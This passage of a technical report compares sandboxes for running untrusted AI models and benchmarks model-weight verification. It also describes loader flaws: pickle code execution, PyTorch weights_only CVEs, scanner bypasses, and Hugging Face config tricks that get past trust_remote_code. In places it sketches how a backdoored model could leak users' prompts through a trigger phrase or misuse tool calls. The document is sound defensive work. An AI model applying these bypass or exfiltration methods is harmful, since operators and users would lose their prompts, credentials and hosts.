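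Kata supports several hypervisors through its runtime, the part of Kata that runs on the host. *Kata Containers 4.0.0 Brings You a New Rust Runtime* (Vancsa, 2026) lists QEMU, Cloud Hypervisor and Dragonball, a built-in hypervisor from Alibaba and Ant Group that is now the default. Kata's website also names Firecracker, which isn't on the list for the new runtime. The older Go runtime is being phased out, but Kata won't remove it before version 5.0.0, which the project forecasts for early 2028.

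GPU passthrough limits the choice of hypervisor. Vancsa reports that both Kata runtimes support it for NVIDIA hardware with QEMU. QEMU contains far more code than Firecracker because it can emulate a very wide range of hardware, including old devices that no inference server needs. An operator who wants a GPU in the virtual machine has to accept that extra code, at least with the configuration Kata's release announcement describes.

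Under Kata Containers, the server's CUDA library sends its ioctl to an NVIDIA driver in the guest kernel, which controls the GPU directly without involving the host's NVIDIA driver. Malicious code that exploits a bug in the guest's driver gains control of only the guest. To reach the host, it would then have to break QEMU, KVM, the IOMMU or the GPU itself. Under gVisor, the same driver bug could be enough to take over the host kernel.

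Passthrough gives one virtual machine the whole GPU, even if the model needs only a tenth of it. The guest can also send the GPU any command, so the next user's safety depends on the GPU resetting properly. Kata's documentation has a separate guide for NVIDIA's vGPU, which lets several virtual machines share a GPU. Sharing is cheaper, but isolation between the virtual machines then depends again on NVIDIA's software on the host.

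The recent Kata Containers *4.4.0* release switches the standard guest disks, which hold the software the virtual machine starts with, to compressed EROFS, the read-only file system that Modelwrap uses for weights. Kata lists this as a breaking change, so an operator who has built a custom guest disk, for example to add an NVIDIA driver, should test that disk before upgrading. Kata's documentation also includes instructions for running the hypervisor without root privileges, which gives an attacker who escapes into the hypervisor less control of the host.

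#### The confidential variant

Kata can also start confidential virtual machines like those Tinfoil uses, and the Confidential Containers project builds on this ability. Version 0.9.0, from July 2024, was the project's first non-alpha release based on Kata's main code and supported attestation on AMD's SEV-SNP processors, according to its *Release Notes for v0.9.0* (2024).

This variant reverses the usual aim of a sandbox by protecting the guest from the host, so it suits an operator whose server runs on someone else's machine. It doesn't confine a malicious model any better than an ordinary Kata pod does, and it may make an attack harder to investigate because the operator can no longer look into the guest's memory.

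Using the confidential variant with a GPU has taken extra work. Red Hat's *qemu-kvm rpm*, an entry in the company's issue tracker, reports that GPU passthrough on SEV-SNP machines needed two temporary AMD patches to QEMU, which Kata applied itself because QEMU had no fix yet. Cloud Hypervisor has since added SEV-SNP support on KVM, with an attestation that covers the kernel and its command line. The attestation would therefore cover a root hash placed on that command line, as in Tinfoil's design.

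### Choosing between them

The table includes an ordinary container for comparison. The entries for Firecracker describe version 1.16.0.

| | Ordinary container | gVisor | Firecracker | Kata Containers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel exposed to the server | The host kernel | gVisor's Sentry, plus the host's NVIDIA driver if the server uses a GPU | A guest kernel | A guest kernel, which all containers in the pod share |
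| GPU access | Through the host's driver | Through nvproxy and the host's driver | None | Passthrough with QEMU, using a driver in the guest |
| Snapshots | With a separate tool | Can save and restore containers; GPU state needs its own handling | Can save and restore microVMs | Can start virtual machines from a template |
| Compatibility | Nearly all Linux software | Most CUDA programs, on selected GPUs and driver versions | Needs KVM, a guest kernel and disk images | Works with Kubernetes; needs virtualization on the host |
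| Suitable inference uses | Verified models from trusted publishers | GPU servers on rented machines, or where passthrough isn't practical | Small models without a GPU, file conversion, tools that run code | GPU servers for models the operator doesn't trust |

For a model that may carry malicious code and needs a GPU, Kata with passthrough is the strongest of these designs because the NVIDIA driver no longer runs in the host kernel. gVisor is easier to adopt because it doesn't need hardware virtualization. Many rented cloud machines don't offer this feature because they are already virtual machines. Kata and Firecracker need either a whole physical server or a cloud that allows one virtual machine to run inside another. Red Hat's *Release notes* cover a Kata-based product that can avoid this nesting with "peer pods", whose virtual machines run alongside the Kubernetes machine.

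gVisor's list of supported device files can matter too. It leaves out the files behind NVIDIA's Multi-Instance GPU feature, which divides one GPU into parts with some separation in hardware. An operator who was counting on that feature to keep two customers apart should check that it works before choosing gVisor.

Snapshots make servers start faster but can undermine verification. Firecracker saves the guest's memory to a file and can later resume from it. *Open Source for the AI Era* (Price, 2026) describes a related method in Kata 4.0, which starts new virtual machines from a template. A snapshot taken after the server has loaded a model contains the weights, and restoring it skips the loader's usual check. An attacker who can edit the snapshot can change the weights or the server's code without touching any signed file. The operator should sign snapshots, or pin their hashes, and verify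 them before every restore. After a publisher withdraws a model, the operator also has to delete the snapshots that contain it.

### What a sandbox leaves open

None of these runtimes can distinguish a malicious request from a legitimate one if the server has permission to make both. Suppose the bad model from the start of this section runs in a Kata pod with internet access. The malicious code can read users' prompts in the server's memory and post them to a website. It doesn't need a bug in Kata or any kernel, because the pod is allowed to send data over the network. gVisor allows such traffic too. A Firecracker microVM has no network card until the operator adds one, but an inference server usually needs some way to receive requests.

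A server on a company network can often use the same connection to reach internal databases, other inference servers and management services that trust anything on that network, including a virtual machine.

Malicious code can also reach outside the sandbox by using the server's credentials. If the server holds a token for a company's storage account, the code can copy the token or use it immediately, and the storage service will accept the login as valid. Unit 42's shell on Azure inherited its permissions in this way, and a stronger sandbox around that endpoint would not have reduced them. On many clouds, a program can also obtain credentials that nobody put in the container by requesting them from the metadata service, an internal address that gives each machine information about itself.

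Tools the model can call run outside the sandbox. When a model calls a tool, the server only returns text that names the tool and its arguments. Another program reads this text and uses its own permissions to run the tool. If that program can delete files or send email, a backdoored model can cause it to do so even while the inference server remains confined.

Tools therefore need their own restrictions. The program that runs them should give each tool only the access it needs, and ask a person before doing anything that is hard to undo. Firecracker suits tools that run code, since most of them don't need a GPU. AWS (2026) offers Lambda MicroVMs for code that users or AI models have written. A developer can give each user or job a separate microVM, and suspend and resume it for up to eight hours. One user's code then can't read another's files on a shared machine, though it can still misuse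 any credentials the developer puts in the microVM.

Malicious code can also send out stolen data in the model's answers, which have to leave the sandbox. For example, the code could save each user's prompts in memory, then reply with them when an attacker, posing as an ordinary user, sends a request containing a secret phrase. This works even if the server can't open outbound connections. Filtering the answers might catch an obvious copy, but the code could encode the data to look like ordinary text. Running a separate server for each customer is a better defence, because each server can then leak only one customer's prompts.

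Wrong or harmful answers leave the sandbox the same way, and remain a matter for testing and monitoring.

### A minimal configuration

An operator can close the network and credential routes with ordinary Kubernetes settings. These are worth making before choosing a hardened runtime, because an attacker who finds a cloud password and an open connection may have no need to escape. The following shows the relevant parts of a pod and of a network policy that applies to it:

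```yaml
# Pod
metadata:
  labels:
    app: model-server
spec:
  runtimeClassName: gvisor      # or the cluster's name for Kata
  automountServiceAccountToken: false
  containers:
  - name: server
    securityContext:
      runAsNonRoot: true
      runAsUser: 10001
      allowPrivilegeEscalation: false
      capabilities:
        drop: ["ALL"]
      readOnlyRootFilesystem: true

# NetworkPolicy
spec:
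  podSelector:
    matchLabels:
      app: model-server
  policyTypes: ["Ingress", "Egress"]
  ingress:
  - from:
    - podSelector:
        matchLabels:
          app: gateway
  egress: []
```

The empty `egress` list blocks the pod from opening any outbound connection. The pod can still answer users' requests forwarded by the gateway, a separate program. An attacker loses the simplest way to send out prompts or private weights, and cannot download more tools. The loader also cannot reach another repository if a configuration file points to one. Lookups of internet addresses fail too, so attackers cannot send out stolen data by hiding it in the names they look up.

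The rule will break some common setups. KServe's helper container downloads the weights from inside the server's pod, so it would lose its connection as well. The operator can instead have a separate job download the model, verify it and write it to a volume that the server's pod mounts read-only. A model spread over several machines also needs connections between them, and the policy should list only those.

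Kubernetes stores network policies but leaves enforcement to the cluster's network software. If that software doesn't support them, Kubernetes still accepts the policy but it has no effect, so this check also fails open. An operator should start a test container under the same policy and confirm that it can't reach a public website, an internal database or the metadata service.

Setting `automountServiceAccountToken: false` stops Kubernetes from placing a token for its own API in the pod. It doesn't affect cloud credentials, so the operator also has to leave storage passwords out of the pod, avoid assigning it a cloud role, and block its access to the metadata service. If a separate job downloads the models, the server doesn't need a Hugging Face token. The gateway can check users' API keys so that they never reach the server, where malicious code could read them.

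`runAsNonRoot` and the two settings after the user number make the server run as an unprivileged user and prevent it from gaining root privileges through a helper program. Dropping all capabilities, the separate privileges that make up root's power on Linux, stops the server from remounting a read-only volume as writable. These settings also add a step to attacks on a virtual machine. For example, the Firecracker flaw from April 2026 required root in the guest, so an attacker starting from an unprivileged server would have needed another bug to gain root first. Inference should still work because NVIDIA's device files are normally open to every user.

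`readOnlyRootFilesystem` prevents malicious code from replacing the server's Python libraries or leaving programs in system folders. The server still needs small private volumes for temporary files and compiled code, and the operator should delete these volumes with the pod.

The `runtimeClassName` line is easy to delete by accident. A pod that names a runtime the cluster doesn't have fails to start, but if the line is missing, Kubernetes uses the cluster's default runtime, which usually runs ordinary containers, and the server works normally without the extra barrier. The operator can add an admission rule that rejects any inference pod without an approved runtime, just as a rule can reject pods without a validation label.

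## Benchmarks of verification and isolation

Operators are more likely to keep verification or a sandbox switched on if it adds little delay. Verification mainly slows startup, because the verifier has to hash every byte of the model. A sandbox can slow startup too, and it can slow the server later, whenever the server makes a system call. How much either delay matters depends on what the server is waiting for at that moment, which is often a disk or a GPU.

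### Hashing on a CPU and on a GPU

Gan and Ghodsi measured hashing on five models. The smallest was ResNet152, an image classifier with 60 million parameters, and the largest was GPT2-XL, a language model with 1.6 billion parameters that takes up 8.6 gigabytes. Their baseline imitated ordinary signing with Sigstore, in which a CPU hashes the whole model sequentially. They used a 64-core AMD Threadripper PRO CPU and an NVIDIA RTX A6000 GPU with 48 gigabytes of memory.

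Hashing GPT2-XL on the CPU took up to 26 seconds, depending on the hash function. At that rate, about 0.33 gigabytes a second, Kimi K3's 1.56 terabytes would take 78 minutes.

On the GPU, they cut the model into blocks of 8,192 bytes and had each thread hash one block. The GPU then combined the results in pairs until it reached the root of a Merkle tree. A model's layers usually lie scattered around GPU memory, so Gan and Ghodsi tried three ways of feeding them to the threads:

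- Copying all the layers into one continuous block first is simple, but it needs as much spare memory as the model itself.
- Hashing each layer separately needs only 54 megabytes extra for GPT2-XL. It is slow for models with many layers, such as ResNet152, which has 932.
- Hashing the layers in place, with a lookup table that tells each thread where its block is, needs the same 54 megabytes and was usually the fastest.

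Hashing the weights in place on the GPU was 11 to 269 times faster than hashing them on the CPU. The speedup was largest for GPT2-XL with SHA-3. If the 26-second CPU time was also for SHA-3, the GPU took about a tenth of a second.

The gain was smaller for SHA-256, a standard choice for signed manifests, because modern CPUs have special instructions for it. Across the three methods, the A6000 computed SHA-256 trees 1.1 to 30 times faster than the CPU. An A100, a data-centre GPU, was up to 52 times faster than the CPU on GPT2-XL.

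Some of this speedup probably comes from the tree rather than the GPU. The baseline hashed the model as a single stream, which uses only one of the machine's 64 cores. A CPU can hash many pieces at once, as the model-signing tool does, but Gan and Ghodsi don't compare the GPU with this approach. Their largest model is about 180 times smaller than Kimi K3, so the results are weak evidence for models spread over many GPUs. An ordinary signed manifest doesn't contain the root hash, so the publisher would have to sign that too.

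### The Intel Labs design

In *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models*, Spoczynski and Melara (2025) propose a similar system for Intel GPUs. The GPU would hash the model inside a protected environment that also covers the CPU, so that nobody could change the weights between the check and their use.

Their paper lists GPU hashing, faster verification and a connection to PyTorch as available now. It says hardware attestation and tamper-proof verification must wait for TDX Connect, an Intel technology for extending a confidential virtual machine to devices such as GPUs. An operator who adopted the current version would therefore get faster hashing at most, without the protection that distinguishes the design from Gan and Ghodsi's.

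Spoczynski and Melara's speed figures for GPU hashing are mostly projections. They write that it cuts the time for a 100-gigabyte model from minutes to seconds, but they don't report measured times for a named model, GPU and baseline. They also claim a delay of less than a millisecond per gigabyte. That would mean hashing more than 1,000 gigabytes a second, over ten times the best rate implied by Gan and Ghodsi's results. The claimed delay also couldn't include moving the weights to the GPU, because one gigabyte takes about 31 milliseconds at the 32 gigabytes a second they give for that connection.

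The paper's CPU estimates are also inconsistent. It estimates that hashing 10,000 models of 50 gigabytes each with SHA-256 would take 50 to 100 hours, or 1.4 to 2.8 gigabytes a second. At that rate, a 100-gigabyte model would take 36 to 72 seconds, but elsewhere the paper says it can take several minutes. The first estimate is still useful as a rough range for one CPU core with SHA-256 instructions.

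The loader in the paper's example code reads the model file once to hash it, then opens the file again by name to load it. The example therefore still has the check-to-use gap that the design is meant to close.

### The cost of checking every read

Tinfoil tested Modelwrap, its tool for preparing dm-verity images, on three models. Building an image took 5 seconds for a 549-megabyte model, just over 4 minutes for a 183-gigabyte one, and 13 minutes 25 seconds for Kimi K2 at 554 gigabytes. The two larger builds ran at roughly 0.7 gigabytes a second, and writing the image took up much of that time. Tinfoil has to build the image only once per release.

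The recurring overhead of dm-verity comes from loading the model. Reading all of the model's files took about 80% longer with dm-verity than without it when none of the model was already in the computer's memory. Once the weights had reached the GPU, dm-verity caused no further slowdown.

Tinfoil describes the disk only as "fast NVMe", a type of solid-state drive, so the 80% is only a rough guide for other operators. The penalty should be smaller on a slow disk or a network volume, where the processor would spend more time waiting for data anyway and could hash one block while the next loads.

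Recent Linux kernels reduce dm-verity's overhead. Each step of SHA-256 needs the result of the one before, so computing a single hash leaves part of a processor core idle. dm-verity usually has many separate 4,096-byte blocks to hash, and Biggers (2025) changed it to hash two at a time on the same core. In an earlier version of this work, Biggers found that raw hashing was 82 to 98% faster on processors that support the method. Reads through dm-verity became only about 35% faster, since reading involves more than hashing, and Biggers warns that this figure varies a lot between runs.

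If the same 35% improvement applied to Tinfoil's machine, loading with dm-verity would take about 33% longer than loading without it, instead of 80% longer (1.8 ÷ 1.35 = 1.33). Tinfoil plans to use the improvement, which is in Linux 6.19.

### A 700-gigabyte model

*How we achieved truly serverless GPUs* (Frye, Belotti and Bubna, 2026) gives a read speed of about 4 gibibytes (4.3 gigabytes) a second for local solid-state drives in the cloud. At that speed, reading a 700-gigabyte model takes about 163 seconds. The delay from verification depends on how fast the operator can hash the model and whether the hashing happens during the read or as a separate step.

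If the loader hashes each piece of data as it arrives, reading and hashing overlap, and startup takes as long as the slower of the two. For weights of size *S*, reading speed *r* and hashing speed *h*, that is the larger of *S/r* and *S/h*, so verification adds no time if *h* is at least *r*.

| How the operator hashes | Speed (GB/s) | Time to hash 700 GB | Delay beyond the 163-second read |
|---|---|---|---|
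| One core, slowest function in Gan and Ghodsi's test | 0.33 | 2,110 s | 1,947 s |
| One core, SHA-256, lower Intel Labs estimate | 1.4 | 500 s | 337 s |
| One core, SHA-256, upper Intel Labs estimate | 2.8 | 250 s | 87 s |
| Four cores at the lower estimate | 5.6 | 125 s | None |
| Eight cores at the lower estimate | 11.2 | 63 s | None |
| GPU, best rate implied by Gan and Ghodsi | 89 | 8 s | Up to 8 s |

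The rows for four and eight cores are calculated as if every extra core added its full speed. The GPU row has a delay because Gan and Ghodsi hash the model after it reaches GPU memory. No single GPU holds 700 gigabytes, so several would share the hashing and the delay would probably be shorter.

With this drive, four ordinary CPU cores are enough to keep the check from adding any loading time. The operator doesn't need a new kind of hash, because a 700-gigabyte model in 17-gigabyte shards has about 41 files, and each core can hash a different one. If the publisher has split the files into smaller pieces, more cores can work at once, but the signed list of hashes gets longer. With 1-megabyte pieces, which Schrock (2025) gives as the model-signing tool's default, the list would need 700,000 hashes. Sigstore has also added the hash function BLAKE3 to the tool. BLAKE3 is built as a tree, so it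 can use several cores on one file.

Other parts of verification take almost no time by comparison. An early table in the model-signing Sigstore README gives 0.6 seconds to verify an 8-kilobyte model, and nearly all of that time must go to fixed work such as checking the signature.

The delay is longer when verification is a separate step, as with the Model Validation Operator, because the server reads the model again afterwards. With four cores, the drive becomes the bottleneck, and the check and the load take 163 seconds each, or 326 in total. If Tinfoil's 80% overhead applied to this drive, dm-verity would take about 293 seconds in total, so it could be slightly faster. It would also catch later changes to the model.

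The second read can be much faster if the machine has enough spare memory. Linux keeps recently read files in the page cache, a part of main memory, and Frye and colleagues give 10 to 40 gibibytes a second for reading from it. The second read of 700 gigabytes would then take 16 to 65 seconds.

Checking the weights in a separate pass before loading them might even make the server start faster. *Cloudburst*, a 2026 engineering post, reports load times for a 117-gigabyte model on one NVIDIA B200 GPU. Loading took 531 seconds when nothing was in the page cache, although the drive could deliver the same amount of data in about 15 seconds. It took 31 seconds when the weights were already cached. A verifier reading the files in order on the same machine would have cached them as it went. Hashing 117 gigabytes on one core at 1.4 gigabytes a second takes 84 seconds, so checking and then loading might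 have taken about 115 seconds instead of 531. The post doesn't test this, and it would work only on a machine with enough spare memory to keep the whole model cached.

Unpacking a model can also take far longer than hashing it. Container images are usually compressed with gzip. According to Frye and colleagues, gzip decompresses about 100 megabytes a second because it can use only one core. At that speed, unpacking 700 gigabytes would take almost two hours. An operator who distributes models as container images should leave the weights uncompressed.

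### When the start is very fast

Running the check while the weights are read from disk avoids a delay only if the disk is the slowest step. The rest of *Cloudburst* describes how to avoid the disk altogether. The engineer saved a snapshot of a running server without its weights, kept the weights in main memory, and copied them to the GPU at 38 gigabytes a second. Total startup time fell from 695 seconds to 9.6 seconds, including 3.1 seconds for loading the weights.

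Hashing those 117 gigabytes on one core during each start would take 84 seconds, almost nine times as long as the start itself. Even 16 cores would need about 5 seconds. A GPU hashing 89 gigabytes a second would take 1.3 seconds.

The operator can also check the weights when a background program copies them into main memory, before any server needs them. The check then doesn't happen during server startup, but the operator has to trust anything that can write to that memory. In *Cloudburst*, the engineer wrote the weights out of GPU memory as one large file, so they no longer match the hashes in the publisher's manifest. The operator therefore has to record a new hash when the weights are known to be good.

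### Start-up time in a sandbox

Three early studies of these runtimes appeared before GPU inference in sandboxes was common. *The True Cost of Containing* (2019) compared gVisor with ordinary containers. AWS's Firecracker paper (NSDI 2020) included microVM boot times. Another 2020 paper compared Firecracker and gVisor on speed and on how much host kernel code each used. The three studies' figures are a poor guide to a GPU server in 2026, because none measured GPU inference and gVisor has since replaced both its main way of intercepting system calls and much of its file handling.

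The largest published start-up results for GPU inference come from Modal, a cloud company that runs its customers' containers under gVisor. Frye and colleagues at Modal report that an inference server can take around 2,000 seconds to start in a simple cloud setup. Finding and testing a machine with a free GPU can take tens of minutes of that. The rest is spent loading the container's files, starting the program on the CPU and preparing the GPU.

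Modal cut the total to about 50 seconds with four measures:

1. It keeps a small reserve of tested, idle GPUs.
2. Its file system fetches only the files that a program opens, and stores content that many containers share in fast caches.
3. It restores the program's main memory from a snapshot, which makes the CPU part of the start about 10 times faster.
4. It restores GPU memory from a snapshot too.

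According to a summary on daily.dev, Modal also reduced the average start time of vLLM and SGLang, another inference server, from about 95 to 14 seconds for a 1 GiB model. Cerebrium's *Reducing GPU Cold Starts with Memory Snapshots* reports that start times fell by more than 80% for some workloads on another gVisor-based system.

These figures come from companies that sell fast starts, and none compares gVisor with an ordinary container on the same machine. They do show that a server under gVisor can start in well under a minute. Frye and colleagues even find snapshots easier under gVisor, because its Sentry already tracks the program's state and can save it without help from the host kernel. Ordinary containers can also start quickly. NVIDIA (2026) reports using snapshots on Kubernetes, without gVisor, to start a 120-billion-parameter model in under 5 seconds, 21 times faster than before.

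Moore and Zenla (2025), in *Goldilocks Isolation*, compared the runtimes directly, but without a GPU. They work for Edera, which sells a rival sandbox. They averaged five runs of each test on a machine with an 8-core Intel Xeon processor and 16 gigabytes of memory, using Docker's ordinary containers as the baseline. In the results below, all four runtimes used the same Linux setup.

| | Docker | gVisor | Kata Containers | Firecracker |
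|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time to start a container | 0.57 s | 0.68 s | 1.91 s | 2.42 s |
| Extra time compared with Docker | – | 0.11 s | 1.34 s | 1.85 s |
| Calculation test, events per second | 368 | 367 | 367 | 184 |

Firecracker's 2.42-second start time is longer than the figure in AWS's paper because Moore and Zenla timed everything up to a running container, while AWS timed only the virtual machine's boot. Operators need the longer figure because a virtual machine can't serve anything until its container is running. Kata used its Dragonball hypervisor in this test, but a Kata pod with a GPU would use QEMU, so its start time could differ.

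Kata's extra 1.34 seconds would add about 0.2% to the 695-second cold start in *Cloudburst*, but 14% to a 9.6-second start, which some operators would notice. Attaching the GPU also takes time, even for an ordinary container. *MQFQ-Sticky* (2025) reports that this step added more than 1.5 seconds in a test with TensorFlow, a machine-learning library, and that loading the GPU software added another 1.5 seconds. An operator worried about start-up time should look at the weights and the snapshots before the choice of sandbox.

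### Why the GPU is mostly unaffected

In the calculation test, gVisor and Kata were as fast as Docker. A sandbox doesn't get involved when a program adds two numbers or reads memory it already has. The processor runs those instructions directly, and gVisor's *Performance Guide* reports no added cost for them. gVisor's costs come from system calls. (Firecracker's result was half as fast, but Moore and Zenla suspect that the container software they ran it with didn't make good use of the four processor cores it had.)

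GPU inference makes few system calls for the amount of work it does. Perot (2023), in *Running Stable Diffusion on GPU with gVisor*, explains that sending code to the GPU takes only a modest number, and that gVisor adds no overhead to the shared memory that carries most of the other traffic. The CPU is often idle while the GPU multiplies matrices, so a system call that gVisor slows slightly during that time does not delay the response to the user.

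Perot gives this as an argument, without timings. gVisor likewise calls the overhead for GPU workloads "negligible". Some nearby measurements support them:

- Cedana's *GPU Interposing and Performance* measured software that intercepts a program's calls to the GPU, which is similar in spirit to gVisor's nvproxy. Over a longer training run of a 120-million-parameter model on an NVIDIA L4 GPU, it added 1.3%. The overhead per training step seemed to grow with the size of the model, however, so the figure may not hold for large ones.
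- dstack's *Benchmarking AMD GPUs* compared a container in a virtual machine with one directly on a physical server, each with a single AMD MI300X. Language model training and inference had comparable speeds, which is encouraging for Kata with GPU passthrough, although the test didn't use Kata.

A sandbox that slows the CPU also slows inference when the GPU has to wait for the CPU, a problem that *Host overhead is killing your inference efficiency* (Frye, Wang and Feng, 2025) describes in inference servers generally. Suppose the GPU needs 20 milliseconds to produce the next token for a group of users, and the CPU needs 5 milliseconds to prepare each step. If the CPU prepares the next step while the GPU works, a sandbox could double the CPU's time to 10 milliseconds without affecting users. If the CPU and GPU take turns, the same doubling lengthens each step from 25 to 30 milliseconds, and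 users wait 20% longer for their answers. Small models are at more risk because their GPU steps are shorter, which gives the CPU less time to finish its work before the GPU has to wait.

An operator can test for this fairly easily by running the same model in an ordinary container and in the sandbox, then comparing tokens per second at low and high load. Results from the operator's own hardware would be more informative than any of the indirect evidence here.

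### Files, network and memory

The sandbox slows programs much more noticeably when they constantly use files or the network. Moore and Zenla sent 10,000 requests to nginx, a web server, and recorded 15 milliseconds for Docker and 220 for gVisor. When they compiled the Linux kernel, which involves opening thousands of small files, both gVisor and Kata were far slower than Docker.

*Caging the Agents* (2026) gives an added delay of 2 to 5 milliseconds for each new network connection under gVisor, and 500 to 3,000 milliseconds for a model to produce its answer. The user of an inference server therefore waits at most 1% longer. The same delay would be a larger share of the response time for a web server that only sends back a small file.

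For inference, file speed matters during loading. *Caging the Agents* puts gVisor's overhead at roughly 20 to 40% for reading a file from beginning to end. According to gVisor's guide, reading from a disk has little fundamental overhead because the disk is usually the slowest part. Both could be right for different disks. For the 700-gigabyte model, an extra 20 to 40% would add 33 to 65 seconds to the 163-second read. This delay would occur at each start, not at each request.

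The guide's results call for some caution because most of its tests used ptrace, an old and slow way of intercepting system calls. gVisor now recommends a faster method called Systrap, but Moore and Zenla still saw the large slowdown with nginx when they used it.

According to gVisor's guide, each container uses a small, mostly fixed amount of extra memory, plus some that grows with the number of open files and connections. This matters to a company running thousands of tiny containers on one machine, but hardly matters for one server that fills several GPUs. Moore and Zenla also measured how fast programs could copy data in memory. Docker and Kata were about equal, while gVisor and Firecracker were noticeably slower. Slower copying could lengthen the time weights take to pass through main memory, but Moore and Zenla copied 100-megabyte blocks and didn't load a model.

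### Confidential machines

Confidential virtual machines add a different kind of overhead, because data has to stay protected as it moves between the CPU and the GPU. *Performance of Confidential Computing GPUs* (2025) measured language model inference with and without this protection on a system that kept switching between models. Throughput was lower with protection, mainly because each model took longer to load. A server that keeps one model loaded for days would lose much less throughput.

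In June 2026, Tinfoil published what it believes are the first public benchmarks of confidential inference on Blackwell, a recent generation of NVIDIA GPUs. According to Tinfoil, earlier public tests mostly covered a single GPU of the previous generation, Hopper, and the only test with several GPUs used emulated drivers. NVIDIA describes throughput on Blackwell as nearly identical with and without protection. Tinfoil says the protection adds overhead to every token it serves.

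An operator who combines confidential mode with dm-verity should expect both to slow the load. Tinfoil's 80% figure covers reading the files from disk but not the protected transfer to the GPU.

### Speed is not evidence of security

None of these benchmarks involves an attacker. A benchmark can measure the 0.11 seconds that gVisor adds to a start, but malicious code could still escape through a bug that the benchmark never triggered. A less secure setup can also score better. dm-verity is faster on repeated reads with `check_at_most_once` turned on, and a pod that skips verification because somebody forgot its label starts sooner than one that checks its model.

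Apart from their timings, Moore and Zenla examined seven container escapes from 2022 to 2024 and concluded that Edera would have stopped all of them, since each one depended on the container sharing a kernel or file system with the host. They reached this conclusion by reasoning about Edera's design, and much of that reasoning would also favour other virtual machines. They left out flaws specific to other kinds of isolation, so the list contains none of the hypervisor bugs that an attacker would look for in a product like theirs.

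## Vulnerability research on loaders and loaded weights

Benchmarks don't test this software against attackers, so researchers have to find its bugs by deliberately trying to make it fail. Since 2025 they have found several ways for an attacker to run code through PyTorch and Hugging Face's libraries, mostly in features that users rely on to load models safely. A team at the University of Toronto has also changed a model's weights in GPU memory, where a check at load time can't detect the change.

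### Why opening a model can run code

PyTorch has traditionally saved models with pickle, Python's own format for storing objects. A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding an object, which Python follows as it reads the file. Most instructions are harmless, such as those that create a list or add an entry to a dictionary. But an instruction can also call any function Python can import, including one that runs a shell command, so loading a pickle file can run code chosen by whoever wrote the file.

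Some publishers include Python scripts with a model. These scripts are a more obvious route of attack, and the loader should import them only if `trust_remote_code` is on.

Formats that hold only data can be dangerous too, because the parser (the code that works out a file's structure) may have a bug. Suppose a file's header lists 1,000 weights but the file contains 2,000. A parser that doesn't check for the mismatch could reserve memory for 1,000 and then copy all 2,000, overwriting the data stored next in memory. An attacker who controls the extra weights can sometimes make the program run their code. Python guards against this kind of mistake, but many parsers for model files are written in C or C++, which don't.

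Safetensors avoids the code execution that pickle allows. A safetensors file has a short header listing the name, number type, shape and position of each tensor (an array of numbers, such as one layer's weights), followed by the numbers themselves. The file contains no instructions to execute, so a correct parser never runs code from it, though a buggy one still might. The format also doesn't secure the configuration file, scripts and chat template stored beside the weights. None of the Hugging Face flaws described below requires a pickle file.

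Converting an older model to safetensors also means trusting whoever does the conversion. HiddenLayer, a security company, found a way to hijack models through Hugging Face's conversion tool, according to TechRadar's *AI models could be attacked, flawed by this Hugging Face security issue*. An operator who converts models in a disposable microVM doesn't depend on a conversion service.

### Two flaws in PyTorch's safe mode

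PyTorch's `torch.load` function, which opens weight files, has a restricted mode called `weights_only` that is meant to follow only the instructions needed to rebuild weights. *CVE-2025-32434* (2025), from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, describes a flaw that let an attacker run commands even in this mode, just by getting someone to load a crafted file. (A CVE number is a public identifier for a software flaw.)

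A second flaw, CVE-2026-24747, followed nine months later in the same mode, which PyTorch's developers built to make pickle safe. *PYSEC-2026-1856*, an entry in the open vulnerability database OSV, describes two checks missing from the mode's parser. PyTorch would apply an instruction meant for dictionaries to other kinds of object, and it didn't compare the number of elements a file declared with the data the file contained. Either mistake could corrupt memory and might let an attacker run code.

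The severity scores of the two flaws, 9.8 and 8.8 out of 10, overstate the difference between them. OSV's *GHSA-63cw-57p8-fm3p* (2026) scores the second on the assumption that a user has to do something, such as open the file, while the 9.8 is based on no user action. In practice, someone has to load the file in both cases.

Operators also have to install both fixes. Debian's *CVE-2026-24747* lists the PyTorch 2.6.0 package in one of its releases as vulnerable. That version has the 2025 fix but not the 2026 one.

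Pickle scanners look for dangerous instructions in a file without running them. A typical scanner has a list of functions that no model should call. An attacker can use a harmful function that the list leaves out, or damage the file in a way that stops the scanner but not PyTorch. In 2025, the security companies Sonatype and JFrog reported bypasses of both kinds in picklescan, a widely used scanner, that let malicious files pass the scan and run their code when loaded. Its developers fixed them in later versions. A scanner is reliable only if it reads a file exactly as the loader does, and an operator should reject any file that makes the scanner crash.

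### Bypassing Hugging Face's safeguard

Hugging Face's libraries should never run code from a model's repository when `trust_remote_code` is off. Pluto Security's *Unauthenticated Remote Code Execution in HuggingFace Transformers via Config Injection* describes how an attacker could use a single field in config.json to get around this in transformers, the company's main library for loading models.

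The library copied every field in that file into its own settings, including internal ones that users were never supposed to set. One internal setting chose which code would run a central part of the model, and its value could be the name of a repository on Hugging Face. The library then downloaded the Python package in that repository and imported it without asking. This worked only if the machine also had an optional package called kernels, which fetches fast GPU code. (It has nothing to do with the operating system's kernel.)

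Hugging Face fixed the flaw by making the library ignore the dangerous fields and load GPU code from outside an official collection only if `trust_remote_code` is on. Pluto Security would have preferred a list of permitted fields, because a list of forbidden ones, like a pickle scanner, protects only against what its developers thought of.

Pluto Security counts about 232 million downloads of vulnerable versions in the roughly six months before the fix. That figure greatly overstates how many machines were at risk, since the kernels package had only about 1.7 million downloads in the same period. Many downloads also come from automated builds that repeatedly install the same software. Pluto Security says, however, that kernels is most common on GPU machines, which often hold cloud credentials and private models. That seems plausible, and those machines include inference servers.

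Hugging Face released a corrected version ten days after Pluto Security's report, but the release notes mentioned a security vulnerability only in passing. The CVE entry appeared 81 days later, on 24 May 2026, so a company that updates only when a CVE appears would have gone without the fix until then. Nearly three months after the fix, vulnerable versions still made up about 23% of weekly downloads.

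In June 2026 another flaw in transformers became public, this time in its support for LightGlue, a model that matches points between images. According to GCVE's *CVE-2026-5241* (2026), the library read a value for `trust_remote_code` from the model's own configuration file and used it in place of the user's. An attacker could therefore switch off the safeguard through a malicious model's configuration file.

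The following month, Zaban and Shani (2026), in *FaceHugger*, described three flaws in diffusers, Hugging Face's library for models that generate images, video and audio. All three had the same cause. The function that downloaded a model checked it for custom code, but the loading step came later and worked out again what to run. An attacker only had to find a case where the two steps disagreed:

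- In CVE-2026-44827, the two steps used different rules to recognise custom code, so a file with an unexpected name passed the check and then ran.
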